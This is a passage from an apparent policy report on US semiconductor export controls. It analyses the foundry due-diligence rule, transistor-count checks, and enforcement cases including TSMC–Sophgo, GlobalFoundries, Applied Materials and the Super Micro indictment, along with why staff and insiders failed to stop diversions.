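Customers guard their chip designs closely, partly because the same foundry works for their competitors. BIS acknowledged in its January 2025 rule for foundries and packaging houses that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a design file, and that performance can be hard to judge from the file. TPP depends on how fast the chip runs and how many operations it completes in each cycle, and neither number appears in a drawing of the circuit. BIS therefore preferred to rely on facts that a foundry can check, namely the production process, which it knows immediately, and the number of transistors, which it can work out with the packaging house.

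Foundry staff may not know what a die becomes after it leaves the factory. Many customers hire a separate packaging house, which may mount two or more dies and several memory stacks on one base. In BIS's example, a customer orders a die just under the transistor limit, then has a packaging house build it into a product that exceeds the performance limit. The foundry's staff would have seen nothing wrong with the die. Packaging staff see and test the whole product, but they then hand it to the customer or a distributor, and neither the foundry nor the packaging house normally learns which server it goes into or who will run it.

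### The foundry due diligence rule

In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat it as a red flag if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Such a product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. BIS later conceded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limit. The red flag didn't cover those chips, so foundries still had to rely on the customer's word.

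The January 2025 rule presumes that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled AI chip that needs a licence for every destination. The foundry or packaging house has to overcome that presumption before it can ship without a licence. Phone makers have used processes of this generation since about 2015, so the presumption covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. As CSIS points out, a foundry may be unable to export even a slow chip if nobody reliable will vouch for it.

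The foundry first checks who designed the chip. If the designer is approved, the foundry can accept the designer's own classification of the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, which includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but also Boeing and the payments company Block. A committee of American agencies decides who joins the list, considering factors such as the company's compliance record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips.

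A designer that is not on the list can be "authorised" instead. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the countries that the United States trusts most on export controls, and no ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. It must also agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS. Until 13 April 2026, meeting these conditions was enough. After that date, the designer also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status lapsed 180 days after it applied.

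Every quarter, the foundry must send BIS a questionnaire about each authorised designer, along with the names and quantities of the controlled chips it has sold to that designer. The questions cover whether there are doubts about the business's legitimacy, whether any party to the deal matches an entry on US government screening lists, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design or package them.

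If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the finished product must have fewer transistors than a set limit. A foundry that packages the chip itself can attest to this. Otherwise, one of 24 approved packaging houses can. CSIS puts the limit at roughly 30 to 40 billion, depending on whether the product contains HBM and on the year of export. Chinese designers cannot become approved or authorised, and no Chinese packaging house is on the list, so under the original rule a Chinese designer of an ordinary chip needed a foreign foundry or packaging house to attest to the product.

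The approved list sensibly leaves government agencies to judge whether an unfamiliar customer is honest, because they have information that a foundry's account manager lacks. The other routes are weaker. Authorised status depends on where a company and its parent have their headquarters, and a front company can arrange to appear to meet both conditions. The packaging house is vouching for a chip whose designer pays it. BIS drew up the first list of packaging houses from public sources and other information available to the government, so a place on it reflects a company's reputation more than how carefully its engineers test.

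### Counting transistors

Suppose a die has an area of 600 mm² and the production process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre, which is about the most that a 7-nanometre process can manage. The foundry's estimate is then:

600 mm² × 90 million per mm² = 54 billion transistors.

This is well above 30 billion, the strictest version of the limit, so the foundry could not attest that the chip was below it. On the same process, a die reaches 30 billion at about 333 mm², or roughly 18 mm by 18 mm.

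The estimate is high because it assumes maximum transistor density across the whole die, which no real chip has. If the actual density were 60 million per square millimetre, the 600 mm² die would have 36 billion transistors, still over the limit. A 400 mm² die would be estimated at 36 billion but have only 24 billion at that lower density, so staff would be delaying a chip that was within the limit. The designer could supply the exact count, but then the foundry would be relying on the customer again.

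The limit applies to everything in the finished package. Two 300 mm² dies have 27 billion transistors each by this estimate, or 54 billion together. A foundry engineer who sees an order for only one of them has no reason to object. A packaging engineer can see both dies but needs the foundry's density figure to calculate the total, so the check works only if the two companies share information.

A transistor count is a crude guide to what a chip does. Apple's larger laptop processors have far more than 30 billion transistors, but nobody buys them for AI data centres. Apple has no trouble because it is an approved designer, but an Israeli start-up with a similar chip would have a problem, since Israeli companies cannot become authorised.

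### Eighteen months of doubt

The foundry rule's legal basis became uncertain soon after it took effect. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, a foundry could argue that the licence requirement no longer applied either. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), raised the problem in an August letter to BIS. He wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had complied with the foundry rule, but he feared that some might stop or might later use the confusion as a defence. Alper, who reported the letter for Reuters, could not get a comment from the Commerce Department or TSMC.

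Foundries apparently kept applying a rule they had a fair argument for ignoring, which is somewhat reassuring. But TSMC was under investigation for an earlier failure at the time, so it had unusually good reasons to be careful.

BIS ended the doubt in November 2026. Moolenaar had suggested that BIS could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and re-establish the foundry requirement separately, and the new remote-access rule does roughly that. According to Holland & Knight, foundries and packaging houses now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorised.

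The amendment also makes it harder to clear other chips from those designers, because foundries and packaging houses have fewer ways to overcome the presumption (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In South Korea's Electronic Times, 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back the "fast track" through approved packaging houses to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 expected the change to hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging houses. BIS now gives less weight to what a packaging engineer attests and more to its own vetting of the designer.

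### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The case that led to the foundry rule involved chips that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 for Sophgo, a Chinese design company with ties to Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining hardware. The House committee says that Sophgo ordered the chips as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions, according to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, citing two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, says that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC. Sophgo has denied any links to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*.

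The chip was the main computing die of Huawei's leading AI processors at the time, the Ascend 910B and 910C. American officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts the number at nearly 3 million. The House committee values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

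An outside laboratory exposed the diversion in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronic products apart, opened an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC notified the Commerce Department, stopped supplying Sophgo and began an internal investigation. TSMC's own staff may also have noticed something, since Li's report says TSMC alerted the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's. Either way, Huawei already had its dies when the alarm was raised. TSMC later cut ties with other companies over similar concerns, according to the House committee. SCMP's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* reports that the United States put Sophgo and companies linked to it on the Entity List in January 2025.

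A careful employee could have noticed the size of the die. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that each of the 910C's two logic dies has an area of about 665 mm². At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, each die would have about 60 billion transistors, more than the 50 billion in the red flag that BIS issued in October 2023, about a year before shipments ended. One argument for letting the order through was that the true count may have been lower than this estimate. Another was that the red flag also required HBM, and the House committee describes the exports as unpackaged dies, so TSMC's staff may never have seen the memory. But they had the layout, and a die that works with HBM must have the connections for it.

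The employee would have needed only to doubt what the customer said about the chip's performance, not to find out about Huawei. Sophgo is also a Chinese company, so a chip above the performance limit would have required a licence even if Sophgo had been its real owner.

The quantity was another clue. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so 2 million of them would take at least 25,000 wafers, and more to make up for defective dies. An account manager could reasonably have asked who was buying so many large processors from Sophgo. The company designed AI chips, so the order was not absurd, but it should have been able to name some customers.

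The most striking clue was that, according to Tom's Hardware, the chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the sanctions. Some of the engineers who worked on the Ascend 910 were probably still at TSMC, and comparing the new layout with the one in the company's archive might have revealed the connection. Confidentiality terms may have prevented this, and apparently nobody was responsible for comparing a new customer's design with that of a former customer under sanctions.

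An order worth $500 million was about 0.3 per cent of TSMC's revenue over those two years. TSMC could have refused it with little financial loss, so greed at the company level does not explain much of this. The amount might well have mattered to whoever managed the Sophgo account.

BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty yet, and the House committee was still calling it "potential" in August 2026, so more than two years after the teardown, other foundries still don't know how large a fine such a failure would bring. In 2025 Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation, which fits the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. BIS doesn't always ask for so much. In 2023 it fined Seagate $300 million for sending Huawei hard drives worth $1.1 billion, or about 27 per cent of their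 value. At the same percentage, TSMC would pay about $136 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the Commerce Department normally begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

### Withdrawing people from Chinese fabs

Under the foundry rule, staff have to judge a customer or a chip. A measure in the October 2022 controls requires much less judgement. "US persons" must have a licence before they support the development or production of advanced chips at fabs in China, even when none of the goods involved is subject to American rules. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. A fab counts as advanced if it makes logic chips on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, or memory chips above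 certain densities. An engineer therefore has to know their own legal status and what the plant makes, but does not have to work out whether a customer is lying.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule, according to press reports from that October. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese memory maker, and stopped supporting machines they had already installed there. Some engineers and executives at Chinese chip companies held American passports and had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. The withdrawals mattered because chipmaking machines need frequent adjustment and spare parts, and a fab can struggle to keep them running without the maker's engineers.

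Employers could act this quickly because their personnel departments already knew who was American and their service managers knew who was working at which plant. Employees also had a strong reason to comply, since the restriction applied to them personally as well as to their employer.

The restriction was broad, however, and at first it stopped some work that BIS did not particularly want to stop. A year later, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS revised the equipment controls and exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, because those companies' own governments can control what they do. A Chinese fab can try to replace American engineers with people of other nationalities. Once the American engineers have left, the United States loses people who could see what the fab was making.

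Restrictions on goods give companies more room to convince themselves that a sale is legal. Applied Materials, which later settled with BIS, made or attempted 56 shipments of chipmaking equipment from South Korea to SMIC, China's largest foundry, between November 2020 and July 2022. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* says the company apparently believed that final assembly and testing in South Korea took the machines outside American jurisdiction, and wrote this view into its internal checklists. BIS said the company had used the wrong legal test. Because the checklists contained the company's view, an employee who followed them would have let the shipments go.

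### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Several allied companies own chip plants in China, and withdrawing all American equipment and support would have hurt them as much as their Chinese competitors. The United States chose instead to trust the plants' managers. It gave TSMC's Nanjing plant and the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end-user" status, which let them import restricted equipment without applying for a licence each time. Applicants tell BIS who owns them and how they keep records, and they certify that they will comply with the status's conditions. Once a plant has the status, its managers are mainly responsible for ensuring that the machines stay there and do only permitted work.

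The three parent companies have good reason to comply, because their most advanced factories at home depend on American equipment and a diversion in China could put that supply at risk. Managers in Nanjing or Xi'an are in a harder position, because they and most of their staff live under Chinese law. A parent company's promise also does not always bind its factory abroad. In 2025 the Chinese packaging plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, stopped following instructions from its headquarters.

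The three companies lost their validated status at the end of 2025. They now need annual approval from Washington, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. TSMC told Reuters that its annual licence lets suppliers ship controlled items to Nanjing without licences of their own. Day-to-day work at the plant has therefore changed little, and its managers still control what happens to the machines. But BIS can now cut the permitted quantities or refuse to renew the licence without first proving misconduct.

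The United States does not extend this trust to the most advanced equipment. It bars extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, from China, even for TSMC or Samsung. If a plant's management proved unreliable, the damage would be limited to what the older machines can make.

### How fabs compare with clouds

A government that relies on foundries has far fewer companies to watch than one that relies on cloud providers. Foundry staff also have more time to investigate customers than cloud staff, whose customers expect to be running within hours or days. A batch of advanced wafers takes about three months to make, and a new design takes much longer to prepare, so an analyst can spend several weeks investigating a customer without delaying an honest order much.

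Foundry staff see a design before production, but then have no further information about the chips unless someone buys one and takes it apart. Cloud staff can keep watching after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

This makes a late discovery much more damaging. If TSMC shipped 2 million dies to Sophgo at an even rate over 90 weeks, Huawei gained about 22,000 dies each week before the discovery, enough for 11,000 of its 910C processors. TSMC could stop the next shipment but had no way to get the earlier ones back. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights was still finding TSMC's dies in 910C samples a year after TSMC cut Sophgo off.

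Governments could also have foundries build controls into the chips themselves, which would preserve some influence after shipment. Ansari warns that the time for this is limited, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. China is trying to end its reliance on those companies, in some cases with help from fab employees who steal process secrets. Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, uses dies of about 400 mm², much smaller than those in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work, since Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC. Losing TSMC has therefore probably forced Huawei to accept a smaller die, but the engineers who receive its layouts now work for a company that does not intend to enforce American rules.

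## Mistakes, deceived staff and failure to ask

Nobody has publicly accused the TSMC employees who handled Sophgo's order of wanting to help Huawei. A control can fail even when every employee involved is loyal. These failures fall into four kinds, depending on what the person applying the control knew.

An error happens when a company knows the rule, has the facts and would have stopped the sale, but because of a slip nobody applies the rule to the facts. Deceived staff lack a fact because a customer has hidden it from them. Supervisors without the right expertise have the facts but cannot tell what they mean. Staff who avoid knowledge have reason to suspect that a sale is forbidden, but they either don't ask the question that would settle it or adopt a reading of the rule that allows the sale. Real cases often mix these, and a company that avoided knowledge has a strong incentive to say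 it made an error.

### A wrong entry in a database

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, settled with BIS in November 2024 over shipments to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese chip-packaging company. BIS had put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020 because of its ties to SMIC. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) lists 74 shipments between February 2021 and October 2022, totaling about 5,697 wafers worth $17.1 million.

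In February 2020 a Chinese customer, called "Company 1" in the letter, told GlobalFoundries to send its finished wafers straight to SJ Semiconductor, which is normal practice in the industry. GlobalFoundries' order system has separate fields for the buyer and the recipient, and its screening software checks both against the government's lists. Somebody entered Company 1 as the recipient and SJ Semiconductor only as part of the address, which the software did not screen. The mistake did no harm until BIS listed SJ Semiconductor, when the software could not match the company because its name was in neither screened field.

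Another customer used the same packaging house, but the recipient field in its account was correct, so the system blocked its shipments after the listing. GlobalFoundries applied for a licence to send them, and it took effect on 30 August 2021. Of the 74 unlawful shipments, 61 left after that date. They continued for more than a year while the company was sending the other customer's wafers to the same packaging house with BIS's permission.

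SJ Semiconductor's name was in the address field for all of these shipments, so a shipping clerk could have noticed it. But the clerk had probably seen the same address for months and had little reason to question an order that the software had cleared. Mistakes that allow a sale also last longer than mistakes that block one, because a customer whose lawful order is blocked complains within days, while nobody complains about a forbidden order that goes through. Even honest staff will therefore tend to leave the more dangerous mistakes in the system.

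GlobalFoundries paid a $500,000 penalty, about 3 per cent of the value of the wafers and roughly 1 per cent of the legal maximum of about $48.5 million for all 74 shipments. *BIS Imposes $500,000 Mitigated Penalty Against GlobalFoundries For 74 Shipments* (2024) explains that the company had reported itself, cooperated and taken corrective measures.

Linklaters' *Due Diligence in China's Semiconductor Value Chain* notes that the case does not involve the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. The wafers were in lightly controlled categories and needed a licence because of who received them. The same wrong entry would also have hidden the recipient if the wafers had held AI processors.

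### False documents

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he faces three counts, including conspiracy to violate the export control law. He pleaded not guilty on 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*.

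Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought more than $300 million of servers containing restricted chips and sent them to China through third countries. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) says the indictment accuses them of giving manufacturers false documents that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. At the time, exporting such servers to those two countries did not require a licence.

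STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) describes one of the alleged transactions. In January 2024 Lui emailed a co-conspirator that a Malaysian company wanted to buy 70 servers. The email included an export-compliance form on which the Malaysian company acknowledged that American rules prohibited sending the servers on to restricted destinations. Lui then ordered 27 of them from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. The packing list for the shipment to Kuala Lumpur stated that the chips could not go to China without a licence. In March a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China.

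If this is accurate, the file contained much of what a compliance officer would normally ask for. A signed form can stop a buyer who does not know the rule or is nervous about lying in writing, but it gives the seller no way to check whether the buyer is telling the truth. Much of the evidence in the indictment would have been hidden from the manufacturer. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. A manufacturer would have seen only Earthmade's payments to it. Prosecutors also allege that participants set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, so even a visit to the declared site might not have revealed the diversion.

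Prosecutors have not named the manufacturers, which they say received false statements. By contrast, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro is accused of diverting Nvidia chips and has pleaded not guilty, NDTV Profit reports.

A careful manufacturer might still have asked how Earthmade, a young company, had found customers for so many expensive servers. World Journal reports that Lui founded it in 2021 after working in the restaurant business. But demand for AI servers was growing very quickly in 2023, and new resellers were common. The purchases also involved more than one manufacturer, so each may have seen only part of the total.

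Other alleged schemes had clearer warning signs. According to Morrison Foerster, the people charged in the ALX Solutions case set up their company 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips they exported. They allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients, and the company failed an end-use check in Singapore. In another case, the company ordering AI chips was called Janford Realtor. A salesperson who accepts a large chip order from a company that sounds like an estate agent may have been deceived about where the chips are going, but has also failed to ask why an estate agent would need them.

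Since November 2026 most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore have needed a licence. An order like the one for 27 servers would now probably reach a BIS officer, who can consult intelligence that a manufacturer doesn't have. But the officer would start with the same documents as the manufacturer.

### Escorts who could not judge the work

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's computer systems. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had "digital escorts", who were Americans with security clearances, enter the repair commands that the engineers supplied.

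The escorts could see every command, but many lacked the expertise to judge it. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience. Even a loyal, attentive escort cannot tell whether a script repairs a server or lets an attacker in if they cannot read the code.

Microsoft has maintained that it told the Pentagon about the programme and gave escorts specific training in protecting sensitive data, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. Such training may teach an escort not to copy a classified file, but it does not teach the systems engineering that takes several years to learn. Top Pentagon officials said they had been unaware of the programme. The security plan that Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention its operations in China or foreign engineers. The arrangement lasted nearly ten years, and ProPublica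 found a vulnerability, not a known breach.

ProPublica describes the escorts as critical to Microsoft winning the government's cloud business a decade earlier. With them, the company could use its existing engineers and meet the citizenship rule by adding a relatively inexpensive person. The rule specified the nationality and clearance of the person with access, both of which are easy to document, and Microsoft met those requirements.

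Microsoft said in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems. In September the Pentagon banned the practice for all its technology suppliers and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers and to use technically qualified escorts. A law that President Trump signed in December extended the ban to people from Russia, Iran and North Korea, and required the defence secretary to brief Congress by June 2026 and then annually for three years. Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for other government customers, but declined to say whether it would keep using escorts.

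The ban is easier to enforce than the requirement for qualified escorts. An employer knows where its engineers work, but someone has to judge whether an escort understands each command.

Digital escorts had nothing to do with export controls, but chip and cloud companies can easily have the same problem. For example, a data centre's compliance lawyer who has to confirm that a customer qualifies for the remote-access rule's recommender-system exemption will probably need an engineer to explain the workload. If the only engineer who knows it well works for the customer, the lawyer is in much the same position as the escort.

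### The Korean assembly line

Applied Materials had expertise in export controls, yet it made or attempted 56 shipments to SMIC from South Korea, worth about $126 million, without a licence. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) says the company had applied for more than 1,100 export licences, over 100 of them for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. It also had a Global Trade Group whose job was to know the rules.

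The equipment consisted of the main parts of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials had built them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sent them directly to China. In spring 2020, expecting that Washington might restrict some of the company's Chinese customers, the Global Trade Group began discussing a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly assemble the equipment and ship it with the remaining parts to South Korea, where workers would finish it, test it and send it to SMIC.

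On 25 September 2020 BIS sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for such equipment. The next day a managing director told employees they needed to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, and the first dual-build shipment left in March 2021.

The Global Trade Group believed that equipment "substantially transformed" in South Korea became a foreign product. The company thought it could ship such equipment without a licence if it contained too little controlled American content to be covered and no foreign direct product rule applied. Its analysis relied heavily on the hours of work done in South Korea. But substantial transformation comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. BIS held that the equipment was still American, because production began in the United States for a specific SMIC order and virtually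 all the parts came from there. For some machines, one module went into storage in South Korea and then on to China without modification.

The company's software worked better than GlobalFoundries' had. It automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block by hand if a shipment met the Global Trade Group's checklist. An employee who released a shipment could feel quite safe, because specialists had approved the procedure and senior executives had made it a priority.

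The company was under strong pressure to find a way to keep selling. It estimated that losing the implanter sales would cost $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion. It had applied for licences to ship the implanters directly from Gloucester, but BIS had not yet approved them. In January 2021 a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately.

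Some evidence suggests this was an honest mistake. BIS and Applied Materials (2026) both describe the company's view as a misunderstanding, and BIS does not say it was a pretence. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action. The company also filed many licence applications, which a company that simply wanted to ignore the law would be unlikely to do.

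But the mistake suited Applied Materials, which badly wanted the sale, and the group that judged the plan lawful had helped devise it. BIS answers exporters' questions about whether its rules cover an item, and an objection from BIS would have ended the Korean plan, but the order records no attempt to ask before the first shipment. Applied Materials probably believed its checklist, but it had much less reason to test that belief than if the belief had cost it money.

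By the time of the $252 million settlement, according to BIS, the company no longer employed the compliance staff and senior executives responsible.

### How often sellers fail to ask

Enforcement cases don't show how common this behaviour is, because most sellers who avoid a question never come to BIS's attention. The best measurement comes from firms in another business, setting up companies for clients. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these firms check who their clients are. International standards against money laundering require countries to ensure that a company's real owner can be identified, which in practice means the firm has to ask the client for certified identity documents.

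The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, some offered extra money for skipping the checks, and others gave the client a profile that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in the replies can be attributed to the wording.

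Many firms did not respond. In 48 per cent of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity documents. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to ask, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms often did not react even to obvious signs of crime. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, perhaps because the havens had faced years of international pressure to regulate this business, while most American states barely regulated it.

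A client who wants to avoid the checks needs only one willing firm. If 22 per cent of the firms that reply ask for nothing, and each decides independently, the chance of finding at least one such firm among *n* that reply is 1 − 0.78^*n*, which is 53 per cent for three firms and 92 per cent for ten.

Some of this applies directly to chips, since shell companies are a common way to hide who is buying them. The effect of extra money probably applies too, because restricted buyers can offer more than the market price. The result about trying several suppliers matters mainly for servers, since a buyer who wants advanced chips made may not have three foundries to try.

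The experiment's percentages do not carry over to chip and cloud sales. A shell company may cost a client only about a thousand dollars, which leaves little money for investigating the client, while a $7.6 million server order can easily pay for an investigation. A large cloud or chip sale also involves meetings, contracts and credit checks instead of a few emails. The experiment most closely resembles sales of small cloud accounts, or of a few servers by a minor reseller. It also measured only what firms asked for in correspondence, and some might have become stricter before registering a company.

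The finding about the rules suggests that ignorance of them was not the main problem, but it does not show that a warning from BIS would be useless. The reminder came from a supposed client who wanted confidentiality, not from a regulator who might inspect the firm. The better record of the tax havens suggests that supervision can change how firms behave.

### What training, rules and data can reduce

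Better data can prevent most errors like GlobalFoundries's. The company's software could have screened the address field, or the company could have searched all its accounts for SJ Semiconductor when BIS listed it. Such measures are cheap and don't require anyone to be more suspicious. The small penalty also gives companies a good reason to report errors they find. It has less effect on a company that avoids learning about its errors, because that company never finds anything to report.

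Training helps staff recognise red flags and catch careless deception. More training soon stops helping against careful deception, because staff need facts from outside the company, such as who paid the buyer or whether another seller has already refused the same order. Supervisors need expertise, which usually means hiring an engineer rather than sending a lawyer on a course. Companies can afford that expertise for large transactions, but they have an incentive to choose the cheapest person who satisfies the rule.

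Clearer rules would have helped in the Applied Materials case, at least on the point the company got wrong. After the BIS order, no exporter can plausibly claim that substantial transformation abroad removes the need for a licence. But the regulations will always have other unclear points, and a company that could lose $1 billion a year has good reason to look for them.

Clarity does not change that incentive, and current penalties may not change it enough. Suppose a seller makes a 30 per cent profit on a forbidden sale and pays a penalty of twice the sale's value if BIS discovers it. The sale is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 15 per cent, since 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. That threshold is higher if the sale also keeps a valuable customer. Applied Materials' penalty equalled about three months of the losses it expected if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. According to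 Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), David Peters of BIS has complained that companies too often treat its penalties as a cost of doing business.

An employee deciding whether to ask an awkward question will rarely do this calculation. They are more likely to notice that colleagues want the order shipped this quarter and that nobody has ever got into trouble for accepting a signed form.

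## Insiders who work against the rule

An insider uses the job to get past the company's checks, whereas a salesperson who accepts a doubtful form leaves the other checks in place. Insiders have some mix of access to goods, files or customer accounts; authority to approve orders or release ones that a colleague has stopped; and knowledge of how the checks work. That knowledge includes which orders trigger a site visit and when the auditors will come, which an outside smuggler has to guess.

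An insider's authority probably matters most. If a warehouse worker steals servers, somebody notices that they are missing, but a senior manager can have the company itself ship the servers, with a matching order, invoice and payment.

Some insiders act on their own initiative because a sale earns them a commission, a bonus or a higher share price. Others act because a buyer or a foreign government has bribed or recruited them. They may be quite junior, since the buyer can pick anyone who handles the order before it ships. Others resign and take what they know to a new employer, perhaps without having broken any rule at the old one. A company can change how it pays commissions and watch for signs of bribery, but neither measure helps when an engineer takes knowledge to a new employer.

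### The Super Micro indictment

The most detailed public account of insiders working against export controls concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe him as a general manager, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

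Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors did not charge the company. The account that follows comes from the prosecutors, and no jury has heard it yet.

Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was Thai and that servers went to the Chinese technology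 group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Company-1 was a much smaller customer at first. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports from the indictment that it brought in $99.7 million in fiscal 2024 and ranked eleventh among Super Micro's customers. The two-year total is about 25 times that, so most of the growth came later, when it should have attracted more attention.

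Prosecutors say the defendants diverted at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about a fifth of the total. Exporters were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule in mid-May, and in January Liaw had allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The deadline had apparently caused the rush, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

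The messages, if genuine, make a misunderstanding of the law unlikely. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw allegedly tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. That August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis and carried on.

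Liaw also owned a large stake in the company he is accused of endangering. The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use* puts his shares at $464 million. The share price fell 33 per cent the day after the charges became public, a loss of about $150 million on a holding of that size. An executive who owns shares can lose money if investigators discover a forbidden sale, but until then the sale adds to revenue and may raise the share price.

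### Checks that shared a person

Super Micro's compliance team did notice Company-1. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment, the team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. In terms of the four conditions, the compliance staff could see a problem and wanted to stop it, but two colleagues with more power allegedly got in their way.

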